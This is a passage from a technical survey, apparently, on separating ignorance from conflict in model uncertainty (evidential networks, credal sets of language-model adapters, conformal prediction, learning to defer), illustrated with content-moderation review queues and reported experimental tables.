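| A review that calls the restaurant bad but the food acceptable for the price | (50, 50) | 0.5, 0.5 | 2/100 = 0.02 | 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 |
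| "Deep learning is data hungry" | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 | 0 |

A confidence threshold would treat the last two texts alike, while vacuity and dissonance separate them completely. Mixed cases fall in between, such as a coin that has landed heads once and tails once. Its parameters are (2, 2), so its vacuity and dissonance are both 0.5.

Dissonance measures conflict only in the wider sense, because its formula uses only the total evidence for each class. It is the same whether the 49 units on each side come from clashing words in one review or from many similar reviews that customers labelled both ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes dissonance as typical of the first case, where different parts of an input suggest different classes.

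### Early experiments with images and text

A network trained only on familiar images may not indicate ignorance when given unfamiliar ones. When Hu and colleagues trained a standard evidential network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it gave arbitrary inputs a vacuity of only about 0.2. They added a generator, a second network that produces images unlike the training data, and trained the classifier to give those images high vacuity. The generator's images start out very different from real photographs and gradually become more like them, so the classifier trains on both easy and hard cases.

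The table shows the AUROC of several scores for separating CIFAR-10 test images from two kinds of unfamiliar image. One kind comes from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability, ordinary network | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Entropy, standard evidential network | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Best rival method | 0.925 | 0.989 |
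| Entropy, network trained with the generator | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Vacuity, network trained with the generator | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement probably comes from the generated images, because the same network's entropy does almost as well as its vacuity. The table also doesn't include results for the standard network's vacuity.

The evidence on borderline images comes from a different test, in which Hu and colleagues trained the network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as unfamiliar images. Familiar images that the network got wrong had very low vacuity and high dissonance, while unfamiliar images had high vacuity. Entropy separated the groups less clearly, with middling values for the borderline images. A review queue would need this pattern of vacuity and dissonance, though the support for dissonance is a plot rather than an AUROC.

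Hu and Khan applied the same idea to text, where outliers are harder to generate because a sentence, unlike an image, cannot be changed in small steps. They used a separate collection of real texts as outliers, along with training examples whose internal representations they had pushed away from the rest. Sentences made of random words did not help. Their model detected unfamiliar texts better than the methods they compared it with.

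In both experiments, vacuity partly reflects what the classifier learned from the outliers it was given. A damaged image file would get high vacuity if those outliers included similar files, but it could get high dissonance if the labelled data included similar files with a mix of labels.

### Evidence for sets of classes

A standard evidential network cannot represent partial ignorance, because it can assign evidence only to single classes. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to sets of classes. In its example, an annotator labels a blurry photograph {husky, wolf} because it shows one of the two but the annotator can't tell which. The hyper-evidential network has one output per class and one per set, and it learns from both single-class and set labels.

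Vagueness is the total belief assigned to sets of two or more classes. The table adapts a three-class example from Li and colleagues to the moderation labels.

| Evidence | Mean probabilities (spam, allowed, harassment) | Vacuity | Dissonance | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for spam, 24 for {allowed, harassment} | 0.13, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 3 for spam, 12 for allowed, 12 for harassment | 0.13, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0 |

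The two rows have identical probabilities and vacuity, but the first is mainly partial ignorance and the second is mainly conflict. The distribution behind the first row is a grouped Dirichlet, which multiplies the ordinary Dirichlet density by the 24th power of the sum of the probabilities of "allowed" and "harassment". This factor favours distributions in which those two probabilities add up to nearly 1, regardless of how the total is split between them.

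Li and colleagues report better results than five other methods on four image datasets. To keep the mathematics manageable, they require label sets that do not overlap, so a platform that uses {allowed, harassment} couldn't also use {harassment, spam}. Annotators must also be able to choose a set, because if the form allows only one label, the network will learn conflict from their split votes.

### Why labels cannot teach the total

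The main objection concerns S, the total that determines vacuity. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) require that honestly reported uncertainty about class probabilities shrink on average as the number of examples grows and disappear in the limit of infinite data. They argue that training on labels does not reward such reporting.

Their argument starts from the training data. Each example supplies a label, but not the true class probabilities or the right amount of uncertainty about them, so there is no correct value of S to compare with the output.

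Averaging an ordinary loss over the Dirichlet distribution rewards false certainty. With evenly split labels, the squared-error loss without its penalty is 0.667 for the parameters (1, 1), 0.505 for (50, 50) and 0.50005 for (5,000, 5,000). More evidence always reduces the loss if the mean stays the same. The network therefore minimizes the loss by outputting infinite evidence, however many examples it has seen.

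A penalty prevents this, but its weight then determines how much evidence the network outputs. Suppose the training data contain many posts like the party photograph, half labelled "allowed" and half "harassment", and the network can output the best parameters for them. The table shows the parameters that minimise the 2018 loss, including its penalty, at three weights.

| Penalty weight | Best parameters | Vacuity | Dissonance |
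|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (25, 25) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | (2.8, 2.8) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | (1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The same posts look like almost pure conflict at a penalty weight of 0.01 and almost pure ignorance at a weight of 1, the final weight in the 2018 method. The number of posts makes no difference because each example adds its own penalty. A real network shares its parameters across many inputs, so its values would follow this pattern less exactly.

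Bengs and colleagues found similar swings when they simulated coin tosses. On their scale, 0 means certainty about the coin's bias and 9.97 means complete ignorance. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the best report was 0 with a penalty weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1 and 9.6 with a weight of 1. At the larger weights, uncertainty fell with more tosses, reaching 3.2 after 100,000 tosses at a weight of 1. The figures are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole set of tosses, whereas the 2018 loss applies it to each toss.

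For ordinary probabilities, squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. But no loss on single labels can make honesty the uniquely best choice for every forecaster who reports evidence counts. Consider two forecasters whose beliefs are the Dirichlet distributions (1, 1) and (50, 50). Both expect each label half the time, so any report has the same expected loss for both, whatever the loss function. If (50, 50) is the best report for one, it is also the best for the other.

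Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) prove a broader result for two large classes of losses, which roughly correspond to penalties that are too weak and too strong. Under these losses, an honest report sometimes scores worse than a dishonest one. They conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss, because the two classes do not quite cover every possible one.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues tested this problem experimentally in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples of artificial data and recorded how much its predicted probability at each input varied between samples. An evidential network trained on one such sample should ideally report about the same spread. Without a penalty, its reported spread was far too narrow, and its evidence was still growing after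 15,000 passes over the data. With a penalty, the spread was wider but still differed substantially from the reference spread, especially where there were no training data. Other penalty weights did not fix this. They explain that the penalty sets a budget for the total uncertainty on the training examples. They also acknowledge that the reference spread is not the true uncertainty, since it depends on the choice of network, loss and training method.

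Collecting more than one label per input is one way around the objection. Suppose a model gives 1,000 posts a probability of 0.5. If every post is contested, two independent annotators will agree about half the time. If half the posts are clearly allowed and the other half are clearly harassment, but the model can't distinguish them, the annotators will always agree. The parameters (50, 50) imply an agreement rate of 0.505 and (1, 1) a rate of 0.667, so pairs of labels can show which parameters are closer to the truth.

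*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how many pairs of labels on the same item are needed to measure the error in a model's reported variance, and gives a way to correct the variance after training. The correction is guaranteed for a slightly perturbed version of the model, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. A platform would need second labels on a random sample of posts. TikTok's usual procedure would not provide a random sample, because it asks a second annotator only after the first has disagreed with the model.

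### Whether a ranking is enough

Evidential networks could still be useful if only the order of their scores matters. Jürgens and colleagues accept this for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where an unfamiliar input only needs to get a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. They think this probably explains the method's strong results on that task. A team that reviews the 10% of posts with the highest vacuity also needs only the order.

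But the penalty can shrink the difference in vacuity that matters most here, between contested posts and posts with no evidence. At a weight of 1, the contested posts in the example above have a vacuity of 0.89, compared with 1 for a post with no evidence. Posts whose labels all agree incur no penalty, so their evidence can grow without limit and their vacuity approaches zero. Vacuity then ranks familiar posts mainly by how contested they are, much as a confidence score would. The gap between the party photograph and the damaged file is so narrow that ordinary errors in the network could easily reverse their order.

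At a weight of 0.01, the gap is between 0.04 and 1, which is wide enough to be useful. But finding a suitable weight requires examples of both contested and unfamiliar inputs, as does checking that the network assigns little evidence to the unfamiliar ones. Outliers like those of Hu and colleagues can help with both tasks.

A ranking by vacuity alone can't determine whether a post with a vacuity of 0.36 and a dissonance of 0.64 should go to a policy expert or back to the uploader for a better file. That decision depends on the levels of both measures, which change with the penalty weight. A team could set cut-offs using cases where it knows what helped, but it would have to reset them after changing the training method. So the reply works for a single queue of unfamiliar inputs, but is much weaker for separating ignorance from conflict.

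### Testing the reported spread

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration, which needs only one label per input. It groups outputs by their whole distribution, not just by mean probability as an ordinary calibration test does, and checks whether each group's mean matches its share of positive labels.

In the earlier example of 200 outputs with a score of 0.88, the half based on little evidence was right 80% of the time and the other half 96%. These outputs pass the ordinary test. They fail Hoarau's test if the model reports a wider spread for the half with little evidence, because the spread then contains information about accuracy that the mean leaves out.

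Hoarau also expresses the test in terms of variance. If r is the share of positive labels in a group and p is a probability drawn from the reported distribution, then:

average of (r − p)² = (r − mean)² + reported variance

The model passes if the left side equals the reported variance, which happens only when r equals the mean. Otherwise, the error is the squared difference between r and the mean. For the 200 outputs, the error is 0.08² = 0.0064 in both halves. Small errors can matter because the difference is squared, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points.

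The main experiment turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an image shows a truck. The models included an ensemble of ten networks, a Bayesian network and a random forest of 100 decision trees. The experiment also included two methods, DropConnect and MC-Dropout, that randomly switch off parts of a network and compare the resulting predictions.

| Model | Error across the ten tasks |
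|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.00 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Bayesian network | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.00 on nine tasks, 0.24 on trucks |
| Random forest | 0.03 to 0.04 |

On simpler artificial data, the random forest's error fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Logistic regression was almost perfect on that data because its straight boundary suited the task. A good result on one task may therefore not carry over to another. The CIFAR-10 tasks had nine "no" images for every "yes", so a model could do well on calibration by giving every image a probability of 0.1.

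Hoarau did not test an evidential network, and passing the test would not have answered the main objection. The test finds spreads that reveal errors in the mean, but it doesn't check whether the amount of evidence is right. If half the labels in a group are positive, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both pass because both have a mean of 0.5. A network could multiply all its evidence by 100, keep the same means and still pass, although its vacuity would be far too low.

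Hoarau proves that if a model passes, its spread adds no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. For such a model, Chow's threshold on the mean is the best rule for deciding whether to accept an output or review it, provided every review has the same cost and quality. Vacuity could then improve only the choice of what to do with the deferred cases.

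## Sets of probability distributions and sets of answers

An evidential network has to learn to estimate how much evidence it has, but ordinary labels don't contain that information. Another approach is to train several models and compare the probabilities they give to the same answer. Averaging the probabilities would hide the models' disagreement, which is the most useful part of the comparison. If one model gives "harassment" a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5.

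A credal set preserves the difference between ignorance and conflict. It is a set of probability distributions compatible with the evidence. With several models, it usually consists of their distributions and every weighted average of them. The lower probability of an answer is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values it combines, so the two bounds are the smallest and largest probabilities among the models themselves.

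Belief and plausibility are also lower and upper probabilities. A mass of 1 on {allowed, harassment} corresponds to a credal set containing every possible way to divide probability between the two labels, so each label has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

### Interval dominance

Interval dominance is a cautious rule for turning these bounds into a decision. It returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the largest lower probability.

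The table shows the rule applied to the tested coin (500 heads in 1,000 tosses) and the new one. Each interval contains the middle 80% of that coin's Dirichlet distribution.

| Coin | Heads | Tails | Answers returned | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested (conflict) | 0.48–0.52 | 0.48–0.52 | heads, tails | 0.04 |
| New (ignorance) | 0.10–0.90 | 0.10–0.90 | heads, tails | 0.80 |

The rule returns the same two answers for both coins, so only the widths distinguish the coins. A pipeline that passes on the set of answers without the widths loses this distinction, as it would if it passed on a single probability of 0.5.

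With two answers, the upper probability of one is 1 minus the lower probability of the other, so the rule commits to an answer whenever that answer's lower probability is above 0.5. An interval of 0.51 to 0.99 is enough. Commitment therefore shows only that the models all favour the same answer, not that their probabilities are close.

With three or more answers, interval dominance may return more than one answer even when every distribution ranks the same answer first. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and another gives them 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Both models rank the first answer highest, but its lower probability (0.38) is below the second answer's upper probability (0.40), so the rule returns the first two answers. A less cautious rule called maximality compares the answers within each distribution and would return only the first. Maximality needs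 the full distributions, whereas interval dominance needs only the lower and upper probability of each answer.

### Five versions of a language model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply interval dominance to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each task, they trained five adapters per model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The five adapters differ in size, in the parts of the model they modify, in learning rate and in the random sample of training data. The spread of their probabilities shows how much an answer depends on training choices that the data don't settle. (A cheaper way to get an interval is to prompt a model for a probability range.)

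The simpler version of the method applies the rule to the first token of the answer. This suits multiple-choice questions, where that token is a letter, but works less well for free answers. In one example, a passage about Diwali says that families prepare special holiday meals, and the question asks what they make for the event. The adapters' probabilities for the token "special" range from 0.029 to 0.938, mainly because some give more probability to the version with a capital S. The largest lower probability of any token is only 0.029, so four tokens remain and the model does not give a single answer.

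The second version compares meanings. It extends up to eight partial answers at a time and drops any that a finished answer dominates. It then uses each adapter to check whether pairs of finished answers mean the same thing, and groups two answers only if all five checks find the same meaning. In the Diwali example, this produced five differently worded answers with the same meaning. Their combined probability ranged from 0.776 to 0.872 across the adapters.

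The rest of the probability, up to 0.224, belonged to answers that the search did not write out. Because these could mean anything, the method adds each adapter's unexplored share to the upper probability of every meaning. It does not commit to an answer if the largest unexplored share exceeds the lower probability of the leading meaning. Here the lower probability, 0.776, is well above 0.224, so the model committed, and its answer was right.

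The table shows how often each model committed, with the accuracy of those answers in brackets. The first two rows use the token version and the others use the meaning version.

| Questions | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (multiple choice) | 83% (97%) | 86% (98%) | 91% (95%) |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 73% (91%) | 88% (93%) | 89% (92%) |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 40% (95%) | 48% (96%) | 31% (91%) |
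| CoQA with the passage replaced | 4% (22%) | 4% (33%) | 8% (32%) |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 32% (96%) | 46% (96%) | 24% (95%) |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 6% (94%) |

On CoQA, replacing the passage reduced commitment from 31–48% to 4–8%. This is a good test of ignorance because the question stays the same but the evidence no longer bears on it. About 26 of the 37 remaining commitments were wrong, but confident errors rose only from about 2% to about 3.5% of all prompts. Manchingal and colleagues did not separately test passages that contradict each other, so the results are weaker evidence about conflict.

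The rule held back less on OpenBookQA. When the supporting fact was wrong, commitment fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, and 89–96% of the committed answers were still right. The models could probably have answered many of the questions without the fact.

The last row shows a false alarm. With a passage, the models' best answers on TriviaQA were right 76% to 86% of the time, yet the rule almost never committed. The adapters had learned to format answers differently, which spread the probability over more wordings than the search could cover and left about 80% unexplored. Nearly every question would have gone to review because of these formatting differences.

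Although the rule has no adjustable threshold, the meaning version behaved almost exactly as if it had one. In every setting, it made the same decision as a threshold of 0.5 on the lower probability for at least 98.4% of prompts. That suits an organisation for which a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth. More generally, if a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs w and deferral counts as 0, the cautious choice is to answer when:

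lower probability ≥ w / (1 + w)

If a review costs 5 and an error costs 50, w is 9 and the threshold is 0.9, as under Chow's rule. With a w of 4, the models answered only 14% to 18% of the CoQA questions and got all of those right.

### Comparison with ordinary ensemble scores

Some of the benefit comes from having five adapters, whichever rule is used. To isolate the rule's effect, Manchingal and colleagues averaged the same adapters' probabilities and ranked the questions by the entropy of the average. The table gives the accuracy at 80% coverage, first with this ordinary score and then with the lower probability.

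| Questions | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 84.0%, 84.5% | 84.5%, 85.0% | 74.3%, 82.5% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 94.0%, 92.0% | 92.0%, 91.5% | 90.5%, 86.0% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 85.0%, 86.5% | 83.5%, 84.5% | 66.0%, 62.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 96.5%, 98.0% | 99.5%, 99.8% | 97.8%, 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.0%, 89.0% | 95.0%, 95.3% | 94.0%, 93.8% |

The lower probability did better in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but many of the gaps are tiny. In the first three rows, half a percentage point corresponds to one answer. The two gaps of about eight points shrink by more than half if the ordinary score is mutual information instead of entropy.

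Both ensemble scores usually beat single-model scores such as semantic entropy. On CoQA, the lower probability was 5 to 7 points more accurate than the best single-model score. But the search took 7 to 12 seconds per CoQA question and comparing meanings took another 5 to 12, while semantic entropy took 2 to 3 seconds in total.

The two coins differ in the width of their intervals. Manchingal and colleagues measured how well the average interval width at the first token separated prompts with a replaced passage from intact ones. Its AUROC was higher than that of ordinary entropy in only two of six comparisons, and the gap was never above 0.06. The width therefore adds little to entropy for spotting missing evidence. It might add more for telling missing evidence from conflicting evidence, where entropy doesn't help, but testing this would require both kinds of case.

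### What the adapters leave out

A credal set built this way depends on which models go into it. Five identical adapters would give intervals of zero width on every question, however little information the model had. For a fixed list of answers, adding an adapter can widen the intervals but never narrow them. With Llama on CoQA, the token version committed on 39% of questions with two adapters and 27% with five. The meaning version is less predictable, because a new adapter also changes which answers the search finds. On Gemma, its commitment rate was 45% with two adapters, 54% with three and 49% with five.

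A width of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a team would have to reset its cut-offs after changing the adapters. Manchingal and colleagues didn't train a comparison group that differed only in random seed or data sample, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from the deliberate differences in design. Because all five adapters share one underlying model, they can all make the same mistakes, which comparing them would not reveal.

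Moderators also cannot use commitment to tell whether a request is harmful. Manchingal and colleagues gave the models 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless instructions.

| Model | Committed on harmful prompts | Committed on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72% | 30% |
| Gemma | 97% | 38% |
| Qwen | 33% | 23% |

On the harmful prompts, the committed answers were refusals. Safety training had made every adapter very likely to refuse, so the models were more certain on these prompts than on ordinary requests. Reviewing only uncertain outputs would miss most of the harmful prompts sent to Gemma, so a review queue would also need a separate check for harm.

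### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction also returns a set of answers, but it needs only one model and comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, split conformal prediction. It starts with a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not see in training.

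Suppose a platform has nine such posts. For each one, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right label. The result is a nonconformity score, which is high when that probability is low.

| Probability of the right label | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

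The platform then chooses an error rate ε, the share of sets that may miss the right label. With n calibration posts, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where:

k = (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up

For an error rate of 20%, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.62. The prediction set for a new post contains every label with a score of at most 0.62, which means a probability of at least 0.38. The party photograph and the damaged file both have probabilities of 0.50 for allowed, 0.40 for harassment and 0.10 for spam, so both get the set {allowed, harassment}.

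The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new post comes from the same source as the nine others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the set contains the right label. The argument requires the posts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They aren't exchangeable if users start posting a new kind of harassment after the calibration. The model doesn't have to be accurate or its probabilities calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

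### A guarantee on average

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets and new posts. The true rate for a particular calibration set would typically differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points if the set had nine posts, and by about 1 point if it had 1,000.

More importantly, the average can hide groups of cases where the sets usually fail. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested this on 15 two-class datasets in which one class was rarer. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time, but on average they did so for only 30.5% of the rare cases. In data on truck components, where 1.7% of cases were failures, some models' sets included the right label for under 1% of the failures. The common class supplies nearly all the calibration scores, so it determines the cut-off.

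Calibrating each class separately raised the average for rare cases to 92.2%, but it requires enough calibration examples in every class. Singh and colleagues advise against a plain separate cut-off for classes with fewer than 50. Similar methods can give a guarantee for each of several chosen groups, but Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can give one for each individual case without assumptions about the data. They note that some applied papers nevertheless describe the sets as personalised measures of uncertainty.

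The guarantee also doesn't apply to the labels a pipeline accepts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right label, and the pipeline accepts the 600 sets that hold a single label. If 516 of those labels are right, the accepted labels are only 86% accurate. The other 400 sets hold two labels each, and 96% of them contain the right one, which brings the overall rate to 90%. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain error guarantees for classifiers that can decline to answer.

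### What an empty set means

An obvious way to use prediction sets for deferral is to accept a label if it is the only one in the set and send everything else for review. Singh and colleagues do this, and they interpret a set with two labels as a sign of an ambiguous case and an empty set as a sign of an atypical input. If that were right, conformal prediction would separate conflict from ignorance with almost no extra work.

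The nine calibration posts are enough to raise doubts. The table shows the sets for three posts at three error rates. Each post's probabilities are listed in the order allowed, harassment, spam.

| Error rate | Lowest probability included | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | allowed, harassment | all three | all three |
| 20% | 0.38 | allowed, harassment | allowed | empty |
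| 30% | 0.60 | empty | empty | empty |

The last post gets either an empty set or a full one, depending on the error rate, because its probabilities are nearly even. In the middle row, the pipeline defers the first post but accepts "allowed" for the second, even though the model gives that label a lower probability for the second post than for the first. The second post's set has a single label only because the runner-up just misses the cut-off.

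With two classes, as in the benchmark, the problem is even clearer. Let p be the probability of the first class and 1 − p that of the second, and let t₁ and t₂ be the lowest probabilities at which each class enters the set. Then:

both labels are in the set if t₁ ≤ p ≤ 1 − t₂

the set is empty if 1 − t₂ < p < t₁

The first condition requires t₁ + t₂ to be at most 1 and the second requires it to be above 1, so a single calibration cannot produce both kinds of set. Every deferred case has two labels when the cut-offs are 0.3 and 0.2, and an empty set when they are 0.9 and 0.3. Either way, the deferred cases are those whose probabilities fall in one band, and nothing marks any of them as atypical. The converter reading of 10, far from all the training data, would still get the single label "aged", and the pipeline would accept it.

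Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, interpret empty sets differently depending on the score. When the score is 1 minus the label's probability, they expect empty sets mainly for highly ambiguous inputs. Other scores add up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the label being scored. In randomised versions of these scores, it is partly random whether the set includes the label that takes the total past the cut-off. If the most likely label has a probability of 0.99 and the cut-off is 0.8, that label alone exceeds the cut-off, and the set is empty if the label is left out. With such scores, an empty set usually means that the model is extremely confident, so Bary and colleagues accept its answer.

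The benchmark's interpretation would make sense with a score that measures distance from the training data. In the simplified converter example, readings from the two classes centre on 0 and 3. If the score is the distance from a class's centre, an error rate of 10% gives a cut-off of about 1.64. A reading of 1.5 is within that distance of both centres and gets two labels, while a reading of 10 is too far from both and gets none. But at an error rate of 20%, the cut-off falls to about 1.28, and the reading of 1.5 also gets an empty set. Even with a suitable score, a team would have to check which inputs get empty sets before sending them to a different place.

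The benchmark also makes the savings from deferring on these sets look more certain than they are. In the benchmark, a missed rare case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Calibrating by class and then deferring 72% of cases gave an average cost of 0.021, compared with 0.340 for a tuned threshold that never defers. An average that low means reviews must have been almost free, since at 0.5 per review, the reviews alone would cost 0.36. Singh and colleagues do report a saving at that price, 0.313 against 0.510 for the tuned threshold. However, the cost of a threshold that never defers shouldn't depend on the price of reviews, so the two comparisons are hard to reconcile.

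### Choosing a reviewer, and doubting the choice

A prediction set with several labels can help choose who should review the case. Bary and colleagues look at each expert's past labels and keep only the cases where both the expert's label and the right label are in the current prediction set. They choose the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases. Suppose one reviewer is right on 90% of all posts but only 70% of those involving "allowed" and "harassment", while another is right on 80% overall and 95% for that pair. A post with the set {allowed, harassment} goes to the second reviewer, while a post with all three labels in its set goes to the first.

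Most rival methods train a model to make this choice. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) presents one of the strongest and also proposes a conformal way to choose several experts to consult on one case. The table compares this trained method with the conformal method, using the same type of classifier, on small photographs and images of skin lesions.

| Method | Accuracy, photographs | Deferred | Accuracy, skin lesions | Deferred |
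|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Trained deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Conformal deferral | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

The conformal method was about as accurate as trained deferral and needed fewer labels per expert, with 1,500 rather than 50,000 for the photographs and 840 rather than 8,000 for the skin lesions. It also lets an organisation add or remove experts without retraining anything. However, it deferred more than twice as many of the skin lesion cases. The experts for those cases were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, so real dermatologists might give different results.

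The method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same label, which causes trouble in cases of ignorance. The party photograph and the damaged file have the same prediction set, so the method sends both to the reviewer who is best at telling harassment from allowed posts. That reviewer is a good choice for the photograph, but sending them the file wastes a specialist's time because it shows only a grey smear.

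In trained deferral, a component called the rejector estimates whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right, and this estimate can itself be uncertain. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the rejector, so that it can return a set containing both "defer" and "don't defer" when the choice is unclear. The paper reports safer decisions on tasks that include images and hate speech. An earlier workshop paper by Fang and Nalisnick tested abstention and consensus prediction. In unclear cases, a platform might, for instance, ask for a human label and accept it only if it matches the model's. The rejector's set measures doubt about who should answer, which can be low even when the answer is very uncertain. For example, if the model can only guess and the reviewer is an expert, the set should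 contain only "defer".

### What a set offers a reviewer

A platform can show the set to a reviewer instead of using it to choose one. Hullman and colleagues ask what a rational person could do with it. Given calibrated probabilities and no other information, a rational person would choose the action with the lowest expected loss. But a prediction set doesn't indicate which of its labels are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it.

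Suppose leaving harassment online carries a loss of 30 and removing an allowed post carries a loss of 10. With the nine calibration posts and an error rate of 10%, both posts below get the set {allowed, harassment}.

| Probabilities (allowed, harassment) | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78, 0.22 | 6.6 | 7.8 | Leave it up |
| 0.30, 0.70 | 21 | 3 | Remove it |

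A reviewer who sees only the set has to treat the posts alike. The reviewer could prepare for the worst label in the set, which means removing both posts. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kiyani and others that this is the best strategy for someone who wants protection against bad outcomes and knows only the set and its guarantee. That might suit a doctor who must not miss a dangerous disease, but a moderator who followed it would remove many harmless posts.

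The 90% guarantee is an average over all posts, and the chance that the correct label is in the set may be quite different for sets containing just "allowed" and "harassment". Reviewers may also misread the guarantee as a 90% chance that this particular post is one of the two, and divide that 90% between the labels according to how common they are.

Showing a set can still help in practice because it narrows the options. This could save a lot of effort with 72 codes for teachers' messages, but very little with three moderation labels. Hullman and colleagues cite experiments in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a prediction set. The benefit depends on what the reviewer already knows. A reviewer who fully understood how posts relate to labels would learn nothing from the set, while one who didn't understand this at all would be poorly suited to make the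 final decision.

Most reviewers are somewhere in between, and they often have information that the model lacks. This also weakens the case for calibrated probabilities. A 0.40 chance of harassment may be correct across all posts that look to the model like the party photograph, but it is no longer right for a reviewer who has read the messages between the two friends.

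## Reading ignorance and conflict from language and vision-language models

Most of the methods described so far need extra training, several models or a set of labelled cases. A team that uses a ready-made language model or vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) may have none of these. But the model computes more than its printed answer, and researchers have looked for signs of ignorance and conflict in its final layer, in the other answers it could have given, and in its stated confidence.

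### Evidence for and against each token

Huang and colleagues' method, Evidential Uncertainty Quantification, starts from the last step before a model chooses a token. For each token in the vocabulary, the model's final layer multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by that token's weights and adds the products to get a raw score. A raw score near zero may mean that all the products are small, or that large positive and negative products cancel out. Softmax uses only the sum, which doesn't distinguish these cases, so the method uses the individual products.

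It treats each product as a piece of evidence, which counts for the token if it is positive and against it if it is negative. It first recentres the products so that the amounts of evidence are as small as possible overall, which stops it from assuming more evidence than the features justify. A fixed formula does this, so the method needs no training. For each token j, the method adds up the evidence for it (e⁺ⱼ) and the evidence against it (e⁻ⱼ), and turns the totals into masses:

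mass on token j = 1 − exp(−e⁺ⱼ)

mass on every token except j = 1 − exp(−e⁻ⱼ)

The remainder of each goes to Θ, which here is the whole vocabulary. Dempster's rule combines all the supporting masses into one mass function and all the opposing masses into another. The two scores are:

conflict score = κ between the two combined mass functions

ignorance score = Σⱼ exp(−e⁻ⱼ)

A shortcut gives κ without listing any sets of tokens. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Sampling ten answers took about 0.9 seconds per example, while the conflict score took 0.001 seconds and the ignorance score 0.005.

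The table applies the formulas to three invented cases with a vocabulary of three tokens ("allowed", "harassment" and "spam"). The last column shows the mass that Dempster's rule would leave on Θ after combining all the evidence.

| Case | Evidence for each token | Evidence against each token | Conflict score | Ignorance score | Mass on Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence on both sides | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | below 0.001 |
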